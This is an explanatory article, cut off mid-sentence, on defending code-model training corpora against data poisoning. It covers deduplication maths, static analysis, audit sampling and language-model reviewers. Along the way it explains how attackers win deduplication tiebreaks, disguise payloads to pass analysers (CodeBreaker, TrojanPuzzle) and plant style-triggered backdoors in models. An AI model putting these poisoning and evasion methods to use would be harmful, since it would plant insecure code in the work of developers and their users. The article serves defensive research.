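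The best remedy for those altered files is usually to restore the last version from before the attack. Deleting the whole repository would needlessly remove legitimate code. An archive that preserves old histories makes restoration possible even after the attacker has overwritten the public history.

Correcting a corpus doesn't correct the copies that other developers have already downloaded, or the datasets they have derived from it. To correct those, the developers have to check for updates and need to have kept the original identifiers. Correcting the corpus also doesn't change a model that has already trained on the poisoned file. The model's developer may have to retrain it or try to weaken the poisoned behaviour with further training. A record of which corpus version went into which model at least lets the developer work out which models to test.

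### What governments recommend

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the joint guidance *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to use reliable sources, record the provenance of their data in a signed, append-only log, verify files with hashes, and sign every approved revision. For datasets of web addresses, they recommend attaching a hash to each item and discarding any item that no longer matches its hash.

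This is sound advice for data with a responsible supplier. A hospital that shares scans with a research group can sign them and answer questions about them. A crawl of GitHub has millions of suppliers, most of whom don't know they are supplying anything. BigCode or Hugging Face could sign a manifest and vouch for how they collected the files, but not for what each author intended.

The agencies acknowledge that crawled data has no trusted curator and no approved original to compare it with. They suggest, among other things, relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a captioned image only if it appears on many different websites. This would work poorly for code. Jahanshahi and Mockus found about 85% of the distinct files in The Stack v2 in only one project, so a rule that required several projects would remove most of the corpus. An attacker with thousands of accounts,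 like the operators of FakeGit, could also satisfy the rule by publishing the same file in many repositories.

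## What does deduplication remove, and what does it leave?

An attacker who publishes the same file in 1,000 repositories will usually get only one copy into the corpus, because most corpus builders remove duplicates. They do this mainly to stop common files from dominating the training data, but it also weakens attacks that rely on repetition or on slightly altered copies of popular files. Deduplication does almost nothing to stop poisoned files that look like nothing else in the corpus, and it may increase their influence by removing clean code.

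### Identical files

The pipeline removes identical files by keeping one file for each hash. *Granite Code Models* (2024) reports using SHA-256 for this.

Builders can compare whole repositories in the same way. Lozhkov and colleagues used the hashes of top-level folders to remove repositories with identical contents. If a malware operator clones a real project and changes one line of its README, the clone passes that check, but a file-by-file comparison still matches the unchanged source files to the originals.

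Comparing hashes misses copies that differ by a single space. For *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of functions and their documentation, the developers removed comments and collapsed whitespace before comparing functions, so copies that differed only in those ways would match. An exact comparison still won't match a copy to its original if the copy replaces a safe encryption mode with ECB.

### How a pipeline finds near-duplicates

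Suppose a popular library contains a 500-token file that encrypts data in a safe mode, and an attacker publishes a copy that changes only one token, the name of the mode.

The pipeline first cuts each file into overlapping windows of, say, five tokens: tokens 1 to 5, tokens 2 to 6, and so on. A 500-token file has 496 windows. The Jaccard similarity of two files, written *s*, is the number of windows that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one. If a copy of the file has one token changed, the five windows containing that token differ, so the two files share 491 windows out of 501 and *s* is 0.98 (assuming no window occurs twice).

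A corpus of 500 million files has about 125 quadrillion pairs, so computing *s* for every pair would take four years at a billion pairs per second. Most pipelines instead use MinHash, which reduces each file to a short list of numbers. To produce each number, a hash function assigns an effectively random number to every window in the file, and the pipeline keeps the smallest. Each distinct window in the two files is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the files' minimums match only if both files contain that window, so the probability of a match is *s*.

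One match is weak evidence of similarity, so the pipeline repeats this with many hash functions. The resulting list of minimums is the file's signature, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates *s*. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a paper on cleaning Somali web text, gives the standard error for *k* hash functions as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*k*). With 200 functions and a true similarity of 0.7, that is about 0.03.

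Signatures are quicker to compare than files, but there are still 125 quadrillion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of them. The pipeline divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, usually called rows, and compares two files only if all the rows match in at least one band. The rows of a given band all match with probability *s*ʳ, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − *s*ʳ, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ. The probability that the pipeline compares the two files is therefore

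1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

With 200 numbers in 20 bands of 10 rows, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 matches in any given band with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. It matches in none of the 20 bands with probability 0.893²⁰, or about 0.10, so the pipeline compares the pair with a probability of about 0.90. That probability falls to 0.44 at a similarity of 0.7 and to 0.02 at 0.5. For the tampered library file, with a similarity of 0.98, it is practically 1.

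### Settings in real pipelines

To find near-duplicates in their code corpus, Tu and colleagues converted the text to lower case, standardised the whitespace, and compared only files in the same file-extension group. They used windows of five tokens and 255 hash functions, divided into 17 bands of 15 rows. Two files counted as near-duplicates if they shared one, two or three bands, depending on the extension. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes a far more thorough search of ordinary web text, with 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20 rows. Even so, searching the English part of C4, a large web dataset, used only about 41.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

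The table shows the chance that each setting brings a pair of files together, calculated from the formula.

| Setting | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.7 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 10 rows | 2% | 44% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 17 bands of 15 rows (Tu and colleagues, one shared band) | 0.05% | 8% | 46% | 98% |
| 450 bands of 20 rows (*Deduplicating Training Data*) | 0.04% | 30% | 99% | over 99.9% |

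Tu and colleagues required three shared bands, which lowers the chance of catching a pair of files with a similarity of 0.9 from 98% to 71%. All these settings would catch a copy with one changed word, but they differ greatly in how likely they are to catch files that an attacker has rewritten more heavily.

Many pipelines then check the similarity of the pairs they have found. The Granite developers measured the similarity of files that landed in the same group and treated those above 0.7 as duplicates. Lozhkov and colleagues also used windows of five and a threshold of 0.7. Pairs above the threshold can still be missed, because the check covers only pairs that the bands brought together.

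Lowering the similarity threshold would catch copies that were altered more heavily, but it also removes more honest material. *Zyda* (2024), which describes a general training dataset that includes code, compares two thresholds on 2 trillion tokens. A threshold of 0.8 left 1.5 trillion tokens, and 0.4 left 1.3 trillion. Most of the duplicates found at 0.8 looked very alike, but at 0.4 the search also began to match documents in different formats.

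### Which copy stays?

Lozhkov and colleagues kept one file from each group of near-duplicates, preferring the repository with more stars and forks and using the latest commit date to break ties. They chose this rule to keep files from the same repository together, but it also protects popular code. If the library has 8,000 stars and the attacker's repository has none, the pipeline keeps the original and discards the copy with ECB. To have that one file kept instead, the attacker would have to buy more than 8,000 stars, and a purchase of that size is easy to detect.

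Most public code has no such protection. If an attacker copies and alters a script from a repository with no stars or forks, the two files tie, and the tie goes to the later commit date, which is normally the attacker's. The attacker could also win by buying a few stars. Hugging Face's rule for The Stack v3 is safer in this respect because its final tiebreak favours the earlier repository. But it favours permissive licences before that, so a tampered copy with such a licence beats an unlicensed original. In each of these cases, the pipeline keeps the poisoned file and removes the original.

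What deduplication removes also depends on whether it runs before or after licence filtering. The Stack v2 team excluded copyleft code before looking for near-duplicates. If an attacker copies a popular copyleft file, alters it and attaches a permissive licence, deduplication cannot keep the original instead of the copy, because the original has already been removed. A corpus builder could avoid this by also comparing the permitted files with the excluded ones.

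Deduplication that keeps the copy from the most popular repository helps an attacker most when that repository is compromised. If the attacker takes over a well-known project and weakens its encryption file, hundreds of smaller repositories may still hold clean copies of the old version. These are near-duplicates with fewer stars, so the pipeline discards them and keeps the poisoned version.

Other rules for choosing which copy to keep have different weak points. *Code2Doc* kept whichever function it processed first, so the result depends on input order. *Zyda* ranked its source datasets, with StarCoder's training data first, and kept the copy from the highest-ranked one. A poisoned file in the top-ranked dataset would replace a clean copy from any other dataset.

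Tu and colleagues kept half of each group, rounded up, ranking the files by stars and then by the repository's creation date. This leaves one file from a pair, as BigCode's rule does. But if an attacker publishes 200 nearly identical scripts that form a group of their own, Tu and colleagues' rule keeps 100 of them, while BigCode's keeps one. Tu and colleagues also put all linked files in one group, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, A and C are grouped together even if they have little in common.

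None of these rules treats differences between copies in a group as a warning sign. If 30 copies of a file use a safe encryption mode and one uses ECB, somebody should inspect that one. But the odd one out may be the only corrected version, because when a project fixes a flaw, old copies in other repositories often keep it for years. In that case, keeping the popular project's file usually improves the corpus, because the fix was made there.

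### What deduplication would have done to published attacks

In early experiments on code models, Schuster and colleagues took 800 files from popular repositories and inserted a few lines into each. For attacks on a particular repository or developer, they used up to three versions of each file: one with the insecure choice, one with a secure choice, and one with other uses of the same library. The files averaged about 225 lines, so the versions of each file were nearly identical.

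The files that Schuster and colleagues planted were nearly identical to the originals, which came from the same 2,800 repositories as the training data. A pipeline like BigCode's would probably have removed almost all of the planted files, since the originals were in highly starred repositories. Schuster and colleagues filtered their data by size and popularity but do not report removing near-duplicates. Without that step, planting the files in the training corpus made ECB the top suggestion for an encryption mode in 100% of tests on their GPT-2 model. They note that a defender could look for the repeated files and that an attacker could respond by basing each version on a different file. The versions would no longer resemble each other, but each would still resemble its original.

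Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 poisoned files by copying each of ten clean files 16 times. When they planted the insecure code openly, the 16 copies were identical, so a simple hash comparison would have reduced the 160 files to ten. In the TrojanPuzzle attack, the copies differed by a few words. Near-duplicate removal would probably have left ten files there too, or 80 if the pipeline kept half of each group. The team removed duplicates from its clean files, but only before adding the poison.

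This experiment doesn't show whether ten files would have been enough. Aghakhani and colleagues used identical copies only to make the attacks comparable, and they expect that a real attacker would do better with more varied files. They concede that a near-duplicate filter could catch TrojanPuzzle's copies, and argue that an attacker could evade it by making the copies less alike, but they did not test either claim. The ten original files also came from repositories that contributed nothing to the clean training data, so the altered copies did not have to compete with the originals to be kept. In a crawl of nearly all public GitHub, the originals would usually be present, which would help the filter.

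Deduplication would probably have removed little of the poison in the later pretraining experiments, because Souly and colleagues used random tokens and Hu and colleagues varied their documents' topics and styles.

### Poison found on the web

The tools that feed junk to crawlers show the same difference. Poison Fountain's 14 captures in Common Crawl were all distinct documents. When Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses directly from the service, 98.0% were unique.

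They also checked whether the planted mistakes recurred, because if they did, a corpus builder could search for known ones. Every mistake they had confirmed by hand appeared only once in the 2,000 documents. The text that did recur was harmless, such as licence notices and the real names of functions. Removing repeated text would therefore remove harmless material and leave the mistakes in place.

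A blogger's self-built tarpit served a small pool of pages under many addresses, with one page appearing at 13 of them, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Removing identical pages would have eliminated only 16 of the 511 captures from the Nepenthes tarpit. When Zhang and colleagues ran the blogger's 55 documents through a reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline, only near-duplicate removal rejected any of them, leaving 38 (69.1%). Both tarpits produce scrambled prose, so these figures show how the method of generation affects deduplication but don't measure how much poisoned code gets through.

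Graf and colleagues simulated inserting poisoned comments into archived web pages. A filter that removed duplicate documents made no difference to how many poisoned pages survived. One likely reason is that the filter compares whole pages, while the comments averaged 37.5 words. If the same comment appears on two otherwise different 500-word pages, the pages share about 33 five-word windows out of roughly 960, a similarity of 0.03. The test may also understate what deduplication does, because a sample of a crawl contains fewer copies than the whole crawl.

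An attacker, or an honest programmer following a bad tutorial, may paste one insecure function into many unrelated files, and comparing whole files will not reveal the repeats. Comparing functions, as *Code2Doc* does, would find them. Deleting every repeat suits a dataset of separate functions, but in a pretraining corpus of complete files it would break many programs, so a builder would do better to use the repeats as a list of code to inspect.

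### Does removing honest copies help the attacker?

Deduplication removes legitimate copies as well as poisoned ones, so poisoned files that have no copies become a larger share of what remains. In the earlier example, the corpus contains 200 planted ECB scripts and 50,000 legitimate files, so the planted scripts make up about 0.4% of the relevant code. If near-duplicate removal halves the legitimate files and keeps all the planted ones, the share doubles to 0.8%. If the legitimate files are mostly copies of 5,000 originals and only the originals remain, the share rises to nearly 4%.

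Deduplication also means that a developer who trains for a fixed number of tokens makes more passes through the smaller corpus, so the model trains on each remaining poisoned file more often. This could matter even if an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the corpus, although extra passes did not always help the attacker in experiments by Aghakhani and colleagues.

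None of the poisoning experiments described here compared a model trained on a deduplicated corpus with one trained on the same corpus with its copies, so they do not measure this effect. In the closest test, Aghakhani and colleagues kept the same 160 poisoned files and doubled the fine-tuning set from 80,000 files to 160,000, which halved the poison's share. The share of prompts with at least one insecure suggestion among ten fell from 41.88% to 36.25% for openly planted code and barely changed for TrojanPuzzle, from 20.42% to 20.0%. For one of the four vulnerabilities, they tripled the set to 240,000 files and again saw no significant difference.

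These results come from adding honest files, but they suggest that removing enough of them to double the poison's share would help the attacker only a little. However, the added files were randomly selected Python files, and few would have involved the functions under attack. Deduplication removes the most from the kinds of code that programmers copy most. If they often copy encryption code, it could remove a large part of the honest examples that compete with the payload. The effect should be smaller for a backdoor with an invented trigger, because no honest examples compete with it.

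Files that programmers copied without malicious intent can also be insecure. If thousands of projects contain the same old file that encrypts with ECB, keeping only one copy makes the corpus safer. Whether deduplication raises or lowers the share of insecure code therefore depends on whether programmers copied secure or insecure files more. A builder could measure the effect without training a model by counting the secure and insecure choices for a few common functions before and after deduplication.

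## Can static analysis find poisoned code before training?

Static analysis automatically inspects code, without running it, for patterns known to be dangerous. Unlike deduplication, which compares files with one another and ignores what the code does, it can find a script that selects ECB even if the corpus holds only one copy and the repository has thousands of stars. But an attacker can run the same tools before publishing, and researchers have shown that files written to evade them usually succeed.

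### How an analyser finds a flaw

The simplest rules search for a fixed pattern. A rule against ECB, for example, might flag every call that creates a cipher in that mode. Other rules check the value of a setting, such as whether an encryption key is too short. Neither kind works well when a call is dangerous only with certain data. Take a web application that lets users download their backups:

```python
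def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
    path = "/backups/" + name
    return send_file(path)
```

The function takes a file name from a visitor's web request, adds it to the backup folder's path, and returns the file at that path. If the name begins with `../`, which means "the folder above", the path leads out of the backup folder and the visitor can read other files on the server. This weakness, called path traversal, was one of the four that Aghakhani and colleagues tried to plant.

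A rule that flagged every use of `send_file` would find this function, but also many harmless ones that always send the same file. Data-flow analysis avoids these false alarms by tracking untrusted data through the program. The analyser has a list of sources, where untrusted data enters a program, and a list of sinks, which are calls that are dangerous when given such data. Here `request.args` is a source, so the analyser marks `name` as untrusted. The program builds `path` from `name`, so the analyser marks `path` as untrusted too. The program then passes `path` to `send_file`, which is a sink, so the analyser reports a flaw.

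The analyser must also recognise functions that make data safe. Flask, the Python library in this example, has one called `send_from_directory`, which only sends files from inside a chosen folder. If the programmer had used it, the analyser would have had nothing to report.

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied analysers' rules for 247 vulnerabilities and sorted them into the same three kinds: fixed patterns, values of settings, and data flow.

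### Malware scanners, and which corpora use them

A malware scanner such as ClamAV instead looks for signatures, which can be hashes of whole files or short byte sequences typical of a known malicious program. It doesn't analyze what the code would do with a visitor's input, so it wouldn't flag `download`.

Signatures can catch some malicious code that file hashes miss. A signature for the lines that the PolinRider attackers added to other people's files would match every infected file, although each has a different hash. Somebody has to discover the malware and publish a signature first, so it's worth rescanning an old corpus when new signatures appear.

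BigCode introduced malware scanning gradually. *The Stack* (2022), the paper on the first version of its dataset, lists removing malicious code as future work. *StarCoder* (2023), published about six months later, reports that a scanner on Hugging Face's platform had marked 654 of the dataset's files as unsafe, and warns that other malicious code may have gone undetected. For version 2 of the dataset, the team ran its own scan with ClamAV.

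According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, that scan covered source files, pull requests, notebooks and GitHub issues. It left out documentation and the answers to 11 million questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers post code to help each other. The Stack Overflow material came to about 10 billion tokens.

None of the filtering steps in that report checks for vulnerabilities, so an openly insecure function like `download` would have stayed in the corpus. Computing time is probably not the main obstacle to adding such a check. If an analyser took one second per file, 1,000 processor cores would process the 528 million files of StarCoder2's main languages in about six days.

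### Payloads planted in the open

Static analysis works well when the payload appears in the file as ordinary code with a known weakness. Aghakhani and colleagues recreated the older attack by Schuster and colleagues, which does not hide the payload. In one version, the payload was code that built web pages in a way that let an outsider insert a script. Semgrep, a widely used analyser, already had a public rule for this weakness, which found every poisoned file.

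The rule would also have removed very little legitimate code. Yan and colleagues found the same insecure call in only ten of about 432,000 Python files from popular repositories, or 0.002%. If a corpus builder knows which weakness an attacker has chosen, filtering for it may remove almost no legitimate code. Normally the builder doesn't know and has to run hundreds of rules, which together remove far more.

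### Payloads written to pass the scan

Aghakhani and colleagues designed two attacks, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, to get past static analysis. They work because analysers examine only the code that would run, while a model learns from all the text in a file. The claim that poisoned files pass static analysis is based on this difference, not on a measured detection rate.

Avoiding the analyser with Covert barely reduced the attack's success rate. The poisoned model included the insecure code in at least one of ten suggestions on 41.25% of prompts, compared with 41.88% when the payload was in the open. TrojanPuzzle, which never writes out the whole payload, succeeded about half as often.

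A corpus builder can search each file's entire text for known payloads. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this would catch Covert but not TrojanPuzzle. Yan and colleagues note that removing comments before training would also remove the poison. But comments explain what code is for, and Aghakhani and colleagues cite research that found them useful for training code models.

Yan and colleagues' own attack, CodeBreaker, keeps the payload in code that runs. It gets past analysers because their rules describe particular ways of writing a flaw, and programmers can usually write the same flaw in other ways. The team produced 50 disguised versions of each of 15 weaknesses and tested them on five analysers. The table's averages cover only the weaknesses for which an analyser has a rule.

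| Analyser | Used to select the versions? | Weaknesses with a rule | Average share that passed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Yes | 15 of 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Bandit | Yes | 10 of 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Snyk Code | Yes | 12 of 15 | 100% | 100% |
| CodeQL | No | 15 of 15 | 94% | 62–100% |
| SonarCloud | No | 13 of 15 | 99% | 94–100% |

Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code show 100% evasion rates because the team kept only versions that those three tools had missed. The results for CodeQL and SonarCloud are more informative. CodeQL caught about 6% of versions on average. It did best on programs that connect to a remote server without checking its identity, where it caught 38%.

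In three case studies, the team also counted versions that the selection step had rejected. Semgrep still missed 84% to 90% of them, and CodeQL missed 62% to 100%.

Recall may be even lower than 6%, because an attacker can choose to plant only versions that the analysers miss. Yan and colleagues used only code that passed all five analysers in their poisoned training files. If one version is copied into many files, a rule tends to catch either all of them or none. That can also help the defender, since anyone who later discovers the version can write a rule that finds every copy.

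The model learned the payload despite the disguise. After one pass through the data, a model with 350 million parameters made at least one insecure suggestion on 25 of 40 prompts with the trigger, compared with 22 when the payload was planted openly. Without the trigger, it did so on one of 40. The model also reproduced the payload in its disguised form, so a programmer who scanned its suggestions would get no warning. By contrast, Covert and TrojanPuzzle teach the model to write ordinary insecure code, which analysers can still catch when the model suggests it.

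A corpus builder could write extra rules and keep them secret, so that attackers couldn't test their files against them. The results for CodeQL suggest that this would catch some poison, but perhaps not much, since most of the disguised versions passed CodeQL even though it wasn't used to select them.

### *Poison with Style*

Filtering a corpus does not protect a developer who downloads a model that someone else has poisoned. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which the attacker fine-tunes an open model on insecure code and publishes it as a helpful coding assistant. The trigger is the layout of the programmer's own code. Many programmers format their code with automatic tools, so the trigger can appear without the attacker adding anything to the prompt.

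The team poisoned a 32-billion-parameter model separately for each of five weaknesses. They then removed functions from real Python scripts, had the model fill them in, and counted an attack as successful if CodeQL found the intended weakness in the completed script.

| Weakness | Poisoned model, trigger layout | Poisoned model, other layout | Original model, trigger layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
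| Path traversal | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The poisoned models became somewhat worse at ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short problems, the original model solved 85.4% and the poisoned ones solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. The model poisoned with SQL injection lost the most, 11.6 percentage points, a drop large enough that a developer who compared it with the original might notice.

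Tran and colleagues tested several defences on the finished models. Adding an instruction to write secure code changed the success rates by less than half a percentage point. SVEN, a method that steers a model towards secure code, reduced the rate to about 20%, but mainly because it broke the code. The share of output that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

Two forms of further training were tested on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters: fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts, and BEEAR, a method for removing backdoors. Both had the most effect on SQL injection, where fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from 72.4% to 60.2% and BEEAR reduced it to 57.8%. For poor input validation, the rate stayed above 93% with either method. Fine-tuning on secure scripts also raised the rate of command injection without the trigger, from 22.3% to 41.6%.

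None of these defences filters training data, but a filter would probably have worked very well on the data in *Poison with Style*. The team used CodeQL to confirm that its insecure training scripts were vulnerable, so running CodeQL with the same rules should have found them. The attack's high success rates are therefore not evidence that poisoned files can get past a static filter. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, kept only code that analysers missed.

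### Weaknesses without a rule

Static analysis can also miss undisguised poison, because an analyser reports only the weaknesses it has rules for. Bandit had no rule for five of the 15 weaknesses in Yan and colleagues' test. Running several analysers helps, because one may have a rule that another lacks.

Coverage also depends on the programming language. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, note that Semgrep supports more than 30 languages and has the most rules for Python. The Stack v2 contains code in more than 600 languages. Most of that code is in popular languages, but the less common ones added to StarCoder2's training data contributed about 250 billion of 775 billion tokens. An analyser could check only part of the code in these less common languages.

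Some flaws don't match any general rule, whatever the programming language. For example, code that lets any user delete any account may look normal. An analyser can't detect the flaw unless someone has specified, in a form it can use, that only administrators may delete accounts.

### Code without its context

Data-flow analysis depends on tracing where data comes from. Suppose the programmer had written `download(name)` and another file in the project passed it the name from the web request. An analyser that received only the file containing `download` would find no source. It could either ignore the function or treat every argument as untrusted, but the second option would produce many false alarms.

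Corpus preparation often removes this context. A pipeline may discard the other file as a near-duplicate or because of its licence, and some datasets split files into individual functions. The builder could avoid the problem by analysing complete repositories before any other filtering, but would then analyse a lot of code that later steps discard.

Some kinds of analysis also require the program to compile, which code from public repositories often doesn't do by itself. The StarCoder2 team faced this problem when pairing source code with the compiler's version of it. It reported that earlier attempts with ordinary source code either had low success rates or needed special methods to find the missing parts. The team instead used about 4 million self-contained solutions to programming problems.

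### Payloads that are not vulnerabilities

The payload can be secure code. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries instead of a competitor's. The suggested code might be safe, in which case a search for vulnerabilities would find nothing wrong with it.

Writing more vulnerability rules also wouldn't help against two attacks described earlier, in which Wang and colleagues taught models to give false summaries of functions and Graf and colleagues taught them to prefer one company to another. A builder would have to look for other signs, such as an unusual number of files that recommend the same little-known library.

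### How much honest code would a filter remove?

Improta and colleagues ran Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack to see how often analysers flag ordinary public code. Using 686 rules, 582 of them about security, Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions. More than half of the problems were poor habits, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding, rather than vulnerabilities. About a fifth of the flagged functions, or roughly 1% of all the functions, had a security problem.

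The choice of rules can greatly change the result. Improta and colleagues compare their figure with the results of an earlier study by Siddiq and colleagues, which found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions in three datasets. That study used PyLint, a tool that also flags long lines and untidy indentation.

A small share of flawed functions can affect a much larger share of files. If every file had ten functions and 1% of all functions were flawed, spread at random, nearly 10% of files would contain at least one flawed function. Removing all those files would also discard a lot of good code. Removing only the flagged functions would keep the rest, but other code in the file might depend on the removed functions.

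Two of the researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 97.75% correct. This shows the warnings were reliable, but not how many flaws Semgrep missed, because the researchers checked only code it had flagged.

A correct warning can also be unimportant. In one example from the study, a model wrote a function that applies MD5, an outdated hash function, to a vehicle listing's identification number. Semgrep flagged the function because MD5 is unsuitable for digital signatures. If the program only needs a short label for each listing, using MD5 may do no harm. Removing such code may still be sensible, since a model that learns to use MD5 for labels might also use it where security matters.

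Analysers can disagree about the same kind of code, such as code with command injection, a weakness that lets an outsider run commands on the computer. Tran and colleagues scanned 6 million scripts from The Stack with CodeQL and found too few with this weakness to fine-tune a model on them. But command injection was among the five most common security weaknesses that Semgrep found in Improta and colleagues' functions. One likely reason is that CodeQL's rules flag a dangerous call only if untrusted data reaches it, while many of Semgrep's flag the call itself. Filtering with CodeQL's rules therefore wrongly removes less code, but it also misses more vulnerabilities when part of the program is absent.

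### Do models trained on filtered code write safer code?

Improta and colleagues also tested whether removing flagged code changes what a model writes. They fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, for one pass each. One copy trained on all 4.4 million functions, and the other on the 4.16 million that remained after the team removed functions Semgrep had flagged and those with syntax errors. Each model then wrote the same 551,641 functions from short descriptions, and the team ran Semgrep on the results. The table's security warning counts are calculated from the totals and percentages in the paper.

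| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all the data | Fine-tuned on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged by Semgrep | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| All warnings | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security warnings | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Filtering reduced the share of flagged functions by more than half without a significant loss on HumanEval. Total warnings fell by 69%, but security warnings fell by only 45%. Much of the improvement was in code that was clumsy rather than dangerous, such as an `if` statement that does the same thing whether its condition is true or false.

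The insecure coding patterns that remained may have come from pretraining. DeepSeek-Coder had been trained on 2 trillion tokens before the experiment began, and the team filtered only the fine-tuning data. Filtering the pretraining corpus as well might have a larger effect, but it would require training a new model from scratch.

The study also used Semgrep both to filter the training data and to score the models. If the second model had replaced some mistakes that Semgrep detects with others that it misses, the results would have looked just as good. Scoring both models with a different analyser, or having security experts review a sample, would be a better test.

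Tran and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on real scripts in which CodeQL had found a particular weakness. Afterwards, the share of completions with poor input validation rose from 3.4% to 38.2%, the share with path traversal rose from 3.5% to 14.2%, and the share with cross-site scripting rose from 0.5% to 2.3%. Models can therefore learn to write insecure code from accidental flaws, though a normal corpus would contain a far smaller share of such code.

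These results concern accidental flaws, which are easier to filter than planted ones. Rule writers concentrate on common programming mistakes, which programmers have no reason to hide. An attacker can pick a weakness that the rules don't cover, or keep rewriting a payload until the analysers miss it. If someone had planted 250 CodeBreaker files in The Stack, Improta and colleagues' filter would probably have left them in and produced the same improvement.

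Improta and colleagues' test would probably also have missed a backdoor, because the descriptions they gave the models would rarely have contained an attacker's trigger. They cite a study of planted flaws by Cotroneo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on fewer than 700 functions and found that insecure output rose faster than the share of insecure training code. That study measured the effect of poison and did not test whether a filter could remove it.

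Filtering out accidentally insecure code might still make some attacks harder. The payload that was rarest in public code was also the hardest for Aghakhani and colleagues to plant. If a builder removed every file that openly selects ECB, nearly all the remaining encryption code would use safer modes. Planted scripts that got past the filter would then have to train the model to choose ECB despite the safer examples in the rest of the corpus. None of these studies tested whether this would increase the number of poisoned files an attacker needs.

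## What can an audit find that automatic filters miss?

Filters remove files that match a rule, and an attacker who knows the rules can write files that don't match. An audit examines the remaining files more closely. Auditors can read a sample of the files, have a language model read many more, or test the trained model for bad behaviour and search the corpus for the cause. A careful reader can notice a flaw that no rule describes, such as code that lets any user delete any account. But poisoned files are hard to find, because an attack may need only a few hundred in a billion.

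### How many files would auditors have to read?

Suppose a corpus of a billion files contains 250 poisoned ones, and auditors read a million files chosen at random. Each poisoned file has a 99.9% chance of staying outside the sample. The chance that all 250 stay outside is

0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

so the auditors have only about a 22% chance of reading even one poisoned file. To raise that chance to 95%, they must sample a share *x* of the corpus for which

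(1 − *x*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

This gives *x* ≈ 0.012, or about 12 million files. At one minute per file and 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need about 110 years.

The auditors would also have to recognise a poisoned file when they read it. If they noticed only half of the poisoned files they read, they would have to sample about 24 million files. Finding one may not lead them to the rest, since an attacker can publish each file from a different account.

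Random samples are much better for measuring common problems. If 3,000 random files contain no example of a certain flaw, auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the files in the corpus have it. They can also use such a sample to check whether a filter for insecure code works, or how much harmless code it removes. But 0.1% of a billion files is a million, so a clean sample is little evidence that the corpus doesn't contain 250 planted files.

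Auditors can do far better if they know what kind of code to look at. In the earlier example, a corpus has 50,000 legitimate files that choose an encryption mode and 200 planted scripts that select ECB. An auditor who reads 750 of these files at random, which takes about 12 hours, has a 95% chance of reading at least one planted script. But somebody has to think of checking encryption modes first, and a planted script may look exactly like an honest mistake.

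Choosing files by their repository's reputation helps less. If all 250 poisoned files come from repositories without stars, and such repositories supply 40% of the corpus, auditors must still sample about 5 million files, down from 12 million.

### Can a language model do the reading?

A language model can read a whole corpus, and unlike an analyser it doesn't need a separate rule for each flaw. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models judge deliberately faulty material. Three researchers checked each of 322 documents from Poison Fountain, about half of them code, for invented programming interfaces, misused real ones, false facts and broken logic. Six language models then did the same.

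The three human raters agreed almost perfectly on whether a document was faulty, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92. Each model agreed much less with the humans' majority verdict, with Cohen's kappas from 0.16 to 0.57. On both measures, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while Fleiss' kappa can compare three or more, and they estimate chance agreement differently, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.92 is only a rough guide to how much worse the models did.

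Kimi-K2, the best of the six, matched the humans' verdict on 80% of the documents. It labeled 59.6% of the documents faulty, and the humans labeled 68.0% faulty. Two raters who assigned verdicts at random at those rates would agree on about 53% of documents. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.57.

The same figures imply that Kimi-K2 found about 79% of the faulty documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the others. It might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, because the documents without a confirmed fault also came from a service designed to produce bad ones. But even at a tenth of that rate, 1.8%, it would wrongly flag about 18 million files in a corpus of a billion clean files.

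The models came closer to the humans on invented interfaces and false facts, which a reader can often check in a single line. All six models reported broken logic and misused interfaces less often than the humans did. Finding those faults requires understanding the whole document. A corpus builder would most want a language model for these faults, since simpler tools can check whether a function exists.

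Models do better at recognising known security weaknesses. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 300 insecure snippets covering the 15 weaknesses from the CodeBreaker study. They wrote half the snippets to get past static analysers, and disguised the other half further to get past GPT-4. The table shows the share each model detected, first when the prompt didn't name the weakness and then when it did.

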